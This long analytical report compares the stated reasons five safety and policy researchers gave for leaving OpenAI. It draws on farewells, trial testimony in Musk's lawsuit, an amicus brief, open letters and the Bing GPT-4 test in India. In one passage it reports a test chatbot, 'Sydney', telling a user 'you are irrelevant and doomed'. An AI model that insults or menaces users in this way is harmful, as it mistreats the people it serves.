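Campbell then asked her colleagues to take seriously the possibility that "our current approach to safety" would not be enough for the vastly more powerful systems that might arrive this decade. She questioned whether the approach would work, not whether OpenAI was following it. Her concern is close to Brundage's statement that no frontier lab was ready for AGI, and neither of them gave details.

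She also urged them to say true things even when inconvenient, and to act with "appropriate gravitas" because what they were building was "not just another tech product". People seldom advise colleagues to do what everyone already does, so each of the four pieces of advice probably contains a mild criticism. But a colleague who was happy with the company could have read them all as encouragement.

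### What the lawsuit was about

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and the company, alleging that they had breached a charitable trust (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims*). He accused them of taking money for a charitable purpose and then using the organisation for a different one. He also sued Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI.

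He wanted the two companies to pay $150 billion to benefit OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and return OpenAI fully to non-profit status.

OpenAI answered that a traditional non-profit could not have raised enough money to build advanced AI, and that Musk had supported commercial structures while he was involved. Altman accused him of trying to hamper a competitor to xAI, the AI company Musk launched in 2023.

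The trial began in late April 2026 before a nine-person jury in the federal court in Oakland, California. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers tried to keep general arguments about AI out of it. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026). Campbell's opinion of OpenAI's safety work therefore mattered only if safety was part of the charitable purpose that Musk said the company had abandoned. David Schizer, an expert on non-profit law paid by Musk's side, testified later the same day that safety was a core part of that purpose.

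*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and that Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case. The finding had nothing to do with safety. It was probably advice that the judge chose to accept, because The Next Web's *Musk's case against OpenAI lands roughly in its first week* had reported earlier in the trial that she, not the jury, would decide the case.

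Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that the judge said in the second week that the trial depended on "who the jurors are going to believe". Because of the time limit, the jurors did not have to decide whether OpenAI had given up its mission, though they may have had to judge what Musk knew and when. The verdict therefore neither supports nor contradicts Campbell's account of the company.

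### Her evidence for Musk's side

Campbell told the court that she started on OpenAI's "applied" team and later moved into research because she found policy and AGI readiness "more interesting", according to live updates on the hearing by the journalist Lopatto (2026). This matches her 2024 account, in which she began with safety policies for the API.

*Sam Altman had a bad day in court* blurs the order of Campbell's roles. It says that OpenAI had two long-term safety teams when she joined and that she worked on the one preparing the world for superhuman AI, which implies she was hired for that work. She first worked on rules for customers. The article's description of the other team matches Superalignment, which started only in mid-2023, but OpenAI had people working on alignment before then, so she may have meant an earlier group. The correct order makes her slightly more credible, because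 she had worked on both the product side and the research side before she compared them.

Campbell's testimony centred on how OpenAI had changed while she was there. She said it had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), a Californian news site. Big Technology reports that she remembered the earlier OpenAI as a place where people talked about AGI safety.

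Campbell did not say any of this explicitly in her farewell, but she probably already believed it in 2024 and did not form the view for the trial. She reminded colleagues that AGI was "not just another tech product", which she would have had little reason to do unless she thought some of them were starting to treat it as one.

Two independent directors resigned after Altman returned in 2023, and Campbell also told the court she had worried that their replacements did not have "the same kind of safety experience". This change of directors may well be one of the unnamed "shifts", since it began a year before she wrote, whereas the turn towards products had been going on for longer.

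Her concern about the directors was reasonable at the time, but it fits the later board less well. In October 2024 Brundage had called recent appointments a step in the right direction. By the trial, the non-profit's board included Zico Kolter, a safety expert who also chaired OpenAI's safety and security committee. Field and Lopatto (2026) reported his testimony that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model's release.

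The press made a more serious mistake about when the teams ended. The Mendocino Voice reported that Campbell learned "at the end of 2024" that OpenAI was going to dissolve AGI Readiness and would also disband Superalignment. OpenAI had already dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Brundage announced the end of AGI Readiness on 23 October, and Campbell had left by the end of November.

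The reporter may have merged two of her answers, or she may have compressed the story herself. Either way, the error makes it seem that OpenAI closed both of its long-term safety teams at once, in a single decision against that kind of work. OpenAI closed them about five months apart, the first after its two leaders quit and the second as its head was leaving. That could still reflect a settled lack of interest, but it could also mean that the company did not replace people when they left.

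Members of the teams could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell said she found none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that about half of her team left the company instead of taking another post. Presumably the other half found acceptable jobs there. If Campbell remembered correctly, her decision to leave was not unusual on her team. But the coverage does not give the team's size or the others' reasons for leaving, and some may have had offers elsewhere.

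Campbell told the jury that "it would be difficult to achieve the mission" without such work. A later witness answered that other teams at OpenAI were doing some of the research that the two dissolved teams used to do, according to Field and Lopatto. Both can be right, because OpenAI could have kept some of the research going and still had no post for a person who wanted to work on digital sentience and the long-term effects of AGI. Campbell evidently doubted that such subjects would survive without a team whose main job was to study them, and the testimony that some of the research continued does little to resolve that doubt.

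### Cross-examination

OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of computing power, such as the supply OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. The question was central to the company's defence, because if the mission required that much computing power, the commercial deals that paid for it served the mission.

Campbell agreed that developing commercial AI products required computing power, but said such power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Whether she was right depends on what the mission is. If OpenAI has to build AGI, she was almost certainly wrong, because nobody expects to build it without a lot of computing power. If OpenAI has to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, it could in principle do so through research and policy while other companies build the systems. She had already made the same distinction in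 2024, in her first piece of advice, so she did not invent it while testifying.

Her answer is less convincing for technical safety work such as Leike's, because someone had to pay for his team's computing power too. Campbell may have been thinking mainly of her own field.

Campbell also acknowledged that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. This cannot have been welcome to Musk's side, as he was presenting himself as the defender of OpenAI's original purpose. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that he had already lost a fight to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial. Gonzalez Rogers had also pointed out to the lawyers that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

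The remark is weak evidence about xAI, because Campbell's experience was at OpenAI. It is more useful as evidence about Campbell herself, since a witness who wanted Musk to win at any cost would have avoided it. It also limits her criticism of OpenAI, because she could think the company fell short of its own mission and still consider it better than a competitor.

In November 2023, Campbell signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return, which seems at odds with her later testimony about what happened to the company after he came back. She explained that she had believed his return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate". She feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about AI safety.

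There is good reason to believe this explanation, although it is convenient. Microsoft had announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman and had assured OpenAI's employees of jobs if they wanted them. The employees who signed the letter threatened that they might leave, so the danger to OpenAI was real. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, gave similar evidence in a recorded deposition. Khaleej Times reported that she described Altman as sometimes deceptive and said he created chaos among the executives, yet had wanted him to remain chief executive because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". An employee could therefore sign without trusting him. Some of the other signatories may have thought as Campbell did, although her testimony can't show how many.

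### Oath, lawyers and the passage of time

Lying under oath is a crime, which gives a witness a strong reason not to invent facts. This deterrent is most effective for claims that other people could contradict, such as whether OpenAI offered the team other jobs. It is much less effective for motives, because nobody could have proved that Campbell left for a reason she kept to herself. An oath also does not stop an honest person from misremembering why she did something.

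The more important effect of testifying, in her case, was probably that she had to answer questions. She chose the subjects of her farewell, which did not mention the 2023 letter or compare OpenAI with its rivals, but in court she had to address both. Her answers make her position clearer than the farewell did, and they partly favour the company.

The lawyers' influence on her account is harder to correct for. Musk's team needed evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its purpose, so they had reason to ask her how the company had changed but not what she had liked about it. Her 2024 message was full of gratitude, calling her colleagues exceptional and saying she was glad the company had supported her research. Hardly any of this warmth appears in reports of her testimony, but the difference in tone alone doesn't show that she had turned against OpenAI.

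The same selection may explain why Campbell's testimony raised a subject she had not mentioned in 2024. According to The Mendocino Voice, she testified that her team was particularly concerned about "concentrations of power", in which a few companies control a disproportionate share of AI's capabilities. This is a natural worry for a team that studied AGI, but it also suited Musk's case, in which each side accused the other of wanting control of OpenAI.

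Cross-examination corrects some of this, but OpenAI's lawyers were also selective. They wanted her to admit that the company needed resources and that its rivals were worse. Neither side had much reason to ask the questions that would best explain her resignation, such as which of her reasons mattered most or whether she would have stayed if OpenAI had offered her a research post under a different manager.

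By May 2026 Campbell also knew that OpenAI had restructured in 2025 and was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Hindsight might have led her to see the events of 2024 as steps towards a commercial company more clearly than she did at the time. But the passage of time may also have made her more candid, because she was no longer writing to people she had worked with that week and could name the changes she had only hinted at in her farewell message.

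Her 2024 message is the better evidence of why she left, because she wrote it at the time, in her own words and on topics she chose. In it, she gives the loss of her team and her work as the main reason, and her testimony is consistent with that. The testimony is more useful for working out what had unsettled her, as long as each item has some support in the earlier message or in the dates. Both the turn towards products and the new board members have that support.

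*Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that Campbell testified she believed OpenAI was abandoning its commitment to safety. The article paraphrases her, and the claim is much stronger than anything she wrote in 2024. She warned then that OpenAI's approach might not be sufficient for future systems, which could be true even of a company entirely committed to safety. She may have reached the harsher view before she resigned and left it out of a friendly farewell, but a paraphrase in a news report is weak evidence that it was among her reasons for leaving.

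## How far the reasons agree

No reason appears in more than three of the five accounts. The most common complaints are that OpenAI handled safety poorly and that it failed to explain or answer for its decisions. Brundage, who wrote at much greater length than the others, gave neither as a reason for leaving.

### The five compared

The table sorts what they said into seven reasons. "At departure" means the person raised the matter in a public statement or farewell message when they left, and "later" means they first raised it after that. A matter counts if the person gave it as a reason for leaving, or criticised OpenAI over it while explaining the departure. Such criticism is included because Krueger announced her resignation and listed her concerns without saying that they led her to resign.

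| Name | Distrust of leadership | Safety practice | Accountability and transparency | Loss of the team or role | Limits on publishing | Opportunity cost | Wish for independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | At departure | At departure | Later | Not stated | Later | Not stated | Not stated |
| Krueger | Not stated | At departure | At departure | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
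| Brundage | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | At departure | At departure | At departure |
| Ngo | Later | Not stated | At departure | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Campbell | Not stated | Later | Not stated | At departure | Not stated | At departure | Not stated |

Kokotajlo's farewell email counts as a statement at departure, although the public did not see it until June, because Ngo and Campbell also wrote their statements for colleagues. Krueger is listed under safety practice mainly because she said she shared Leike's concerns. Texts signed by several people count only if they explain why the signatories resigned. The letter Kokotajlo wrote with Saunders in August 2024 therefore counts, but two texts from April 2025 that opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure do not.

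A reason marked "Not stated" may still have played a part. Only Ngo has come close to ruling one out, writing that bad safety policies were not a significant factor. The columns leave out Brundage's feeling that he had done much of what he set out to do, and Ngo's doubt about how anyone could reliably help AGI go well.

Two entries are especially open to dispute. The first is Ngo's distrust of the leadership. In the farewell that Transformer quoted, he named no leader and said his unanswered questions made him doubt the value of his own work. The table therefore lists those questions as a complaint about transparency, and dates his distrust of the leaders from early 2025, when he first called them untrustworthy. But he described that distrust as a significant factor in his leaving, so he must have felt it when he left in November 2024. If the table recorded what people believed when they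 left instead of what they said, that cell would read "at departure".

The other is Campbell's entry under safety practice, which depends on her 2026 testimony about the new directors and OpenAI's commitment to safety. In 2024 she only advised colleagues to consider that the company's approach might not be enough for much more powerful systems. If that advice counts as criticism, her entry becomes "at departure", and Brundage probably needs an entry too, since he wrote that no frontier lab was ready for AGI. A reader who gives little weight to answers prompted by Musk's lawyers could argue for changing Campbell's entry to "not stated".

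### The balance of push and pull

Only two of the five, Kokotajlo and Ngo, said that distrust of OpenAI's leaders contributed to their decision. Brundage and Campbell both cited opportunity cost, and Kokotajlo and Brundage both complained about limits on publishing. Only Brundage said he wanted independence from the industry, and only Campbell said she was leaving because her team had gone.

The last two columns, opportunity cost and the wish for independence, are pull reasons, and the other five are push reasons. When they left in the spring, Kokotajlo and Krueger gave four push reasons between them and no pull reasons. In the autumn, Brundage, Ngo and Campbell gave three of each between them.

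Each of the three who left in the autumn still had a complaint, but these were milder than the earlier ones. Brundage found the publishing rules too much for him personally, though reasonable in principle, and Campbell regretted the end of a team without blaming anyone. Ngo's unanswered questions come closest to what Kokotajlo and Krueger had said, and he gave no pull reason. Brundage gave two of the three pull reasons, so the autumn balance between complaints and pull reasons comes mostly from him.

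The autumn statements lean towards push as well if Brundage's opportunity cost counts as partly a push reason. He included the limits on publishing in that cost, because staying at OpenAI meant giving up work he could not publish there.

All four entries marked "later" are push reasons. This probably reflects who was asking as well as what the former staff felt. Kokotajlo's additions came in an interview about why safety staff were leaving and a letter in favour of regulation, and Campbell's came in answers to lawyers in a lawsuit about OpenAI's conduct.

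### Why the balance shifted

The people who trusted OpenAI least may have left first. Kokotajlo was already thinking of leaving before the board crisis, whereas Brundage and Campbell signed the letter calling for Altman's return and stayed for about another year. The differences between the two groups also seem to have lasted. On his LessWrong profile, Kokotajlo still says he left because he lost confidence in OpenAI. Brundage later founded an institute that takes no cash from AI developers, which suggests that his wish for independence was sincere. Ngo fits this pattern less well, because he distrusted the leaders but stayed until November.

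Changes at OpenAI are a second possible explanation, but they would lead us to expect harsher statements in the autumn, not milder ones, because on balance a governance researcher had more to object to in October than in April. Since April the company had dissolved the Superalignment team, opposed California's safety bill, lost several senior executives and started planning to restructure. It had also withdrawn the threat to former employees' equity, and Brundage thought its new board members were a step in the right direction. The changes do explain Campbell's main reason, which she could not have given in the spring because her team still existed.

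The five also had different aims when they spoke. Krueger was telling the public what needed to improve, in the middle of a scandal, while Ngo and Campbell were saying goodbye to people they liked. Brundage was looking for help. In his essay he asked readers who might want to join him as a co-founder or research assistant to fill in a form, and asked whether an existing organisation would host the project. He also regretted how polarised the field had become and hoped to work with people across it, so airing a grievance would have helped him little.

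The same people's statements on other occasions are a good test of this explanation. Ngo was much blunter ten weeks later, when correcting strangers on a forum, and Campbell was more specific in court. Brundage criticised OpenAI sharply in 2025 but did not change his account of why he had left. Kokotajlo fits less well, because writing to colleagues did not make him gentle. He told his team in his farewell that they were rushing ahead and rationalising it.

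A difference in purpose probably best explains the mild tone of Ngo's and Campbell's messages. It doesn't explain Brundage's reasons well, because he acted on them for the next year and a half. The simplest explanation is that he wanted something different from what Kokotajlo wanted.

### The same conclusion from different diagnoses

Brundage and Campbell both concluded that they could do more good outside OpenAI. Brundage thought he could be "more effective externally" in preparing the world for AGI, and Campbell believed she could pursue the mission "more effectively externally". Ngo implied something similar by planning to continue his research independently. When they left, neither Kokotajlo nor Krueger said anything about where a person could do the most good.

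The agreement is also narrower than it looks, because neither Brundage nor Campbell argued that people in general should leave OpenAI. Brundage told most people who could work there to do so, with an exception for some policy research. Campbell was describing her own prospects after the company had broken up her team.

They also reached that conclusion for different reasons. Brundage wanted independence that no AI company could give him, whereas Campbell might have stayed if OpenAI had kept a place for her work.

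The departing staff disagreed about what was wrong, so different changes would have satisfied them. Krueger wanted better records, enforced rules and accountability for decisions. OpenAI could have made all those changes under the same executives, and Ngo would still have distrusted them. Kokotajlo wanted a large shift of effort into safety research. That would have resolved much of Kokotajlo's complaint, but Ngo said better safety policies would not have changed his own decision much. Brundage traced the danger to competition between companies that cannot check whether their rivals are cutting corners, and replacing one company's leaders would not change that.

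The departing staff agreed more when they were not explaining their resignations. Kokotajlo and Brundage both wrote that neither OpenAI nor the world was ready for AGI. Ngo and Campbell both distinguished between building AGI and making sure it turns out well.

The three who left in the autumn also gave colleagues similar advice. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* highlighted Brundage's request that staff speak their minds and raise concerns inside the company. Campbell asked them to say true things even when inconvenient, and Ngo hoped they would be clear about when decisions really served the mission. All three left within about six weeks and asked for more candour, so they had probably noticed a lack of it. This may be the nearest thing to a shared view of what was wrong at the company, but it does not appear in the table because none of them gave it as a reason for leaving.

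### How independent the five are

The agreement among these five people is much weaker evidence about OpenAI if they influenced each other's views, and at least four of them had the chance to. Brundage managed Krueger and Ngo, and worked closely with Campbell. Kokotajlo also worked on governance, but he did not describe any of the other four as an influence on his decision.

Colleagues in a small group attend the same meetings, hear the same rumours and discuss them with each other. If Krueger and Ngo both thought that OpenAI did not explain itself properly, they may have based that view on the same few events or picked it up from each other.

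Some of them also referred to earlier departures. Krueger said she had decided to leave without knowing that Sutskever and Leike were leaving, but she endorsed their concerns once she knew. Campbell gave Brundage's exit and the end of his team as part of her reason for leaving, so the two resignations are not separate verdicts on OpenAI. She also nearly repeated his phrase about being more effective externally a month after he published it. That may be a coincidence, since the phrase is ordinary policy jargon, or it may show that she had found his reasoning persuasive.

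Some evidence also suggests that they left independently. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that the departures had "not been like a coordinated thing" and that people were "sort of individually giving up". He had left by then and may not have known what his former colleagues were planning, but he had no obvious reason to play down a coordinated protest. Brundage did not thank any of the other four for comments on drafts of his essay, though he did thank Steven Adler, who left later that year.

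The differences between their accounts are even better evidence that each was describing a personal decision. People who had agreed on a story, or picked up their opinions from one another, would probably have given more similar reasons. Krueger and Ngo had the same manager, yet they shared only one complaint with each other and none with him. The differences also give critics of OpenAI less agreement to cite.

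Kokotajlo's and Krueger's accounts are the best pair to treat as independent. The two left a month apart, neither referred to the other, and both had misgivings about OpenAI's approach to safety. But Krueger wrote her thread after Leike's, and she is listed under safety practice largely because she agreed with him.

### The brief in Musk's lawsuit

In April 2025, several of the five signed the same documents for the first time. On 11 April, twelve former employees asked to file an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. An amicus brief lets people outside a case offer the judge information or arguments. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed it for them.

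Of the five, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Ngo and Campbell (listed under her full first name, Rosemary) signed, but Brundage did not. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) also names Adler, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Todor Markov and Girish Sastry among the signatories. The group included both governance staff and technical researchers.

The brief opposed OpenAI's plan to remove its business from the non-profit's control. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) described a dispute between corporate leaders who wanted to give investors control and critics who thought business interests should come second to humanitarian goals. Lessig argued on behalf of the twelve that the change would abandon the original mission. It would also "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders"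 who had relied on OpenAI's commitments, according to a passage quoted by NBC San Diego.

Much of the brief described what those commitments had been. It recounted meetings and memos, including a 2020 all-staff meeting, according to Firstpost. The Decoder reports that the signatories said OpenAI had used the non-profit's control to attract recruits, and that they warned a company run for profit might cut corners on safety. The brief's factual claims did not help the judge, but they are its most useful part for anyone studying the signatories. However, they were not sworn testimony, and OpenAI's lawyers had no chance to question the twelve signatories about them.

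The brief is better evidence of why people joined OpenAI than of why they left. Goldman reported that the signatories accused the company of betraying the mission that had attracted them, but a person can join because of a promise and leave for an unrelated reason. Kokotajlo and Krueger resigned in April and May 2024, months before reports of the restructuring plan appeared, so the plan cannot have been why they left. Ngo and Campbell left after those reports, but neither mentioned the plan in their farewells.

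### The letter to the attorneys general

The second text was an open letter to Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They could block the restructuring because OpenAI operates in California and is incorporated in Delaware. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* reports that the signatories sent the letter on 17 April and made it public on 23 April.

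More than 30 people signed, including three Nobel laureates and several law professors. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine former OpenAI employees. The Associated Press counted ten because it included Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser, and the printed list of signatories confirms ten. Of the five, only Kokotajlo and Krueger signed. Adler, Hilton and Sastry also signed both texts.

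The letter Not for Private Gain (2025) starts from OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which define its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and forbid it to work for anyone's private gain. The signatories argued that building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose. They quoted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who said in 2019 that the true mission was "for AGI to go well for humanity" and not for OpenAI to build it. Ngo and Campbell had drawn the same distinction in their farewells, although neither signed the letter.

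The legal argument depends on who can hold the company to its purpose. The non-profit's directors had a fiduciary duty to the public, meaning they were legally obliged to act in its interest, and the attorneys general could enforce that duty. Under the plan, control would pass to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. Only shareholders could sue over that balance, and they would usually want more profit.

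The signatories listed six safeguards at risk. They said outright that the plan would end two of them, the rule that profit comes second to the mission and the enforceable duty to the public. The non-profit would also lose its ownership of any AGI by default. They were less certain about the other three. They relied on news reports that the cap on investors' profits would go. They did not know whether OpenAI would keep a mostly independent board or its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI and start helping it.

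They also argued that no price could compensate the non-profit for losing control. They said the plan was like a charity founded to develop nuclear technology safely selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other charitable work. OpenAI replied that the changes would strengthen the non-profit, which would grow as the business grew.

OpenAI's conduct comes up at only one point in the argument. The company might have claimed that it needed to stay ahead because humanity would be safer if OpenAI built AGI first. To rebut this, the signatories gave six examples from its record:

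- reports that its testing had become less thorough
- safety tests rushed to meet a release date
- the broken promise of computing power for the Superalignment team
- private lobbying against regulation that it supported in public
- Altman's attempt to arrange a huge expansion of computing infrastructure, after he had said that limiting its supply might soon become important
- the exit agreements

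Several of these overlap with complaints that Kokotajlo, Krueger or Leike had made. But every example cites press reports or OpenAI's own publications, and none relies on what the ten former employees who signed had seen at work. Former staff's confidentiality agreements would explain this choice, as would a lawyer's preference for sources that anyone can check. The report of less thorough testing dates from April 2025, about a year after Kokotajlo and Krueger resigned.

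The signatories don't explain in the letter why any of them left OpenAI. They could hardly have given a common reason, because Hedley left in 2018, Nisan Stiennon in 2020 and Hilton in 2023, and most of the other signatories had never worked there.

### What a shared signature shows

People who agree with a joint text enough to sign it may still care most about very different parts of it. Krueger might have signed the letter for its demand that the board receive prompt answers from management, which is close to her own call for accountability. Kokotajlo might have signed because he no longer trusted OpenAI to police itself and wanted someone else to be able to police it. The letter wouldn't show this difference. Drafters also tend to remove anything that would discourage people from signing, and personal reasons for resigning are an obvious candidate.

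A signature is better evidence of what a person was prepared to say in public on that date. By April 2025, Ngo and Campbell were willing to accuse OpenAI of betraying its mission, which neither had done in a farewell message. This adds little for Ngo, who had already called the leadership untrustworthy in January. It matters more for Campbell, whose earlier criticism had been much gentler. She signed about a year before she testified for Musk in 2026, so she had already said publicly that OpenAI had strayed from its purpose before his lawyers questioned her.

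Campbell's signature on the brief is not counted here as a stated reason for leaving, because the brief is about a plan she did not mention when she left. If it were counted, she would also be listed under accountability and transparency. Four of the five would then share that reason, and it would look like the main cause of the departures.

The brief and the letter should not count as separate evidence either, because Lessig filed the brief and signed the letter, five former employees signed both, and the letter cites the brief in a footnote.

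Joint texts also make it easier for a company to attribute the same motive to all the signatories. OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that "some of these former employees" now worked at Anthropic, a competitor. The group behind the letter replied that none of its signatories from OpenAI did. Even if some did, a later job would be weak evidence of why any particular person resigned.

Brundage's absence from both lists is hard to interpret. He might have declined to sign to protect his independence, disagreed with the legal argument or never received an invitation. He was probably not reluctant to offend OpenAI, since he had publicly criticised the company only a month earlier.

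## What the statements leave out

The five departure statements contain very little that an outsider could check. Hardly any of them ties a complaint to a specific decision, date or person. Even Brundage, who gave details about the reorganisation of his team, gave no example of research that OpenAI had held back. The statements therefore give readers little basis for judging whether the company was slightly careless or behaved scandalously.

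One checkable event recurs in their later accounts. Kokotajlo in 2024 and Campbell in 2026 both said that Microsoft had tested GPT-4, then an unreleased OpenAI language model, on users of its Bing search engine in India before a safety board had approved it.

### The Bing test in India

The Deployment Safety Board was a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft. In a 2023 document on its safety practices, Microsoft explained that the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model that reached one had to go to the board ahead of its first release or its use in a product. According to the document, this process dates to 2021, and GPT-4 was among the models that went through it.

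The first public trace of the test was a complaint on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. A user posting as Deepa Gupta wrote that a chatbot called Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled what journalists got from Bing's new chatbot three months later. According to Semafor, Microsoft did not initially disclose the Indian tests. When it did, it said they had used earlier models, a description vague enough to include an early GPT-4.

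Kokotajlo gave a second-hand account of the matter in his New York Times interview of June 2024, which the NZ Herald republished. He said that some OpenAI employees believed the test version of Bing contained GPT-4, and that others had told him Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

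Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied it, saying the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own document, which dates the joint board's process to 2021. Perhaps the two companies agreed on a procedure first and named the board later.

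Later accounts mostly support Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval and that Altman did not tell OpenAI's board. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Tasha McCauley, a board member at the time, found out informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI at the time, told the magazine that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

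Microsoft may also have withdrawn its denial. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says that the company confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India after the New Yorker article appeared. Madhyamam quotes no statement and names no spokesperson, so the date of the confirmation is uncertain. If the confirmation is genuine, Kokotajlo was right about the model and Shaw was wrong, but it would not by itself prove that the test lacked the board's approval.

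It is less clear who was responsible for the test. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against it, but also that OpenAI's leadership did not know about it at the time. Someone at OpenAI must have known enough to object. By this account, Microsoft broke the rule, and the case against OpenAI is that it let the breach pass and that Altman kept it from his directors.

Campbell, called as a witness by Musk's lawyers, brought up the incident in court on 7 May 2026. The Californian news site Piedmont Exedra reported that all three witnesses the jury heard that day suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. But according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell said the model itself had not posed a huge risk. She said it was important "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", so that people could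 rely on the company to follow its own procedures.

That reading is sensible. A chatbot that insults a few users in India does little harm, but the test showed whether the two companies would keep to a rule when it was inconvenient. Her testimony adds less evidence that the breach happened, because the story was widely known by then and the reports do not say how she learned of it.

Another story about the safety board, involving a different model, came out in the same week of the trial. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a recorded deposition in which Mira Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the board's review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Her evidence is more damaging to OpenAI than the Indian test, because it concerns a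 decision inside the company and comes from the executive Altman was speaking to. None of the five has mentioned the episode, and they may not have known about it.

None of them mentioned the incident in India when they left. Kokotajlo spoke about it two months after he resigned, and Campbell almost eighteen months after. It may not be why either of them left, even though it is the best-documented incident in their accounts.

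### The Right to Warn letter

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, noted in June 2024 that the Bing claim was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the interview, and that Microsoft denied it. He saw one possible explanation for such thin charges in the open letter now known as the Right to Warn letter, which Kokotajlo and others published the same day, 4 June.

Thirteen current and former employees signed the June 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Of the five people compared in this report, only Kokotajlo is named. Six of the OpenAI signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked there, so the list doesn't show whether any of the others signed. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

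The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers and weaknesses of their systems that outsiders don't, and that the companies had only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with the public. Without effective government oversight, they said, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

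Whistleblower law mostly protects people who report something illegal, and much of what worried the signatories was lawful because no one had yet regulated it. A company that released a model after a rushed safety test might be taking a serious risk without breaking any law, and an employee who revealed it would have had little protection. Lawrence Lessig, who represented the group without charge, told the New York Times that employees were "an important line of safety defence" and that this defence would be lost if they could not speak without retribution.

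The letter asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism through a person's vested equity
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise
- to support a culture of open criticism, including criticism made to the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected
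- not to retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. She said employees already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. These channels met at most part of the second request, because the signatories wanted one that also reached regulators and outside experts. She did not say whether OpenAI accepted the other three requests.

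Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who later took over some of Brundage's projects, attacked the fourth commitment in posts that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces. He supported protecting whistleblowers, but thought this version would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement. He argued that disclosing a laboratory's confidential information could itself be dangerous, and that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they feared a leak. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed with the last point. She wrote that her colleagues included her in launch discussions, knowing that she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

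"Carte blanche" overstates what the letter asked for. It accepted that employees should first use an anonymous process wherever an adequate one existed. Two signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, said the threat of publication was meant to make companies build such a process. But the letter did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, and an employee with a grievance would be a poor judge of that. Mowshowitz supported the first three commitments but thought the fourth went too far.

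### Why the details are missing

The signatories blamed confidentiality for the missing details, and they are surely right about some of them. Hilton, who also signed, explained that under the papers employees signed when they joined OpenAI, they could lose vested equity if the company dismissed them for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality. He gave OpenAI credit for since withdrawing that clause, but the company could still fire an employee or sue for damages.

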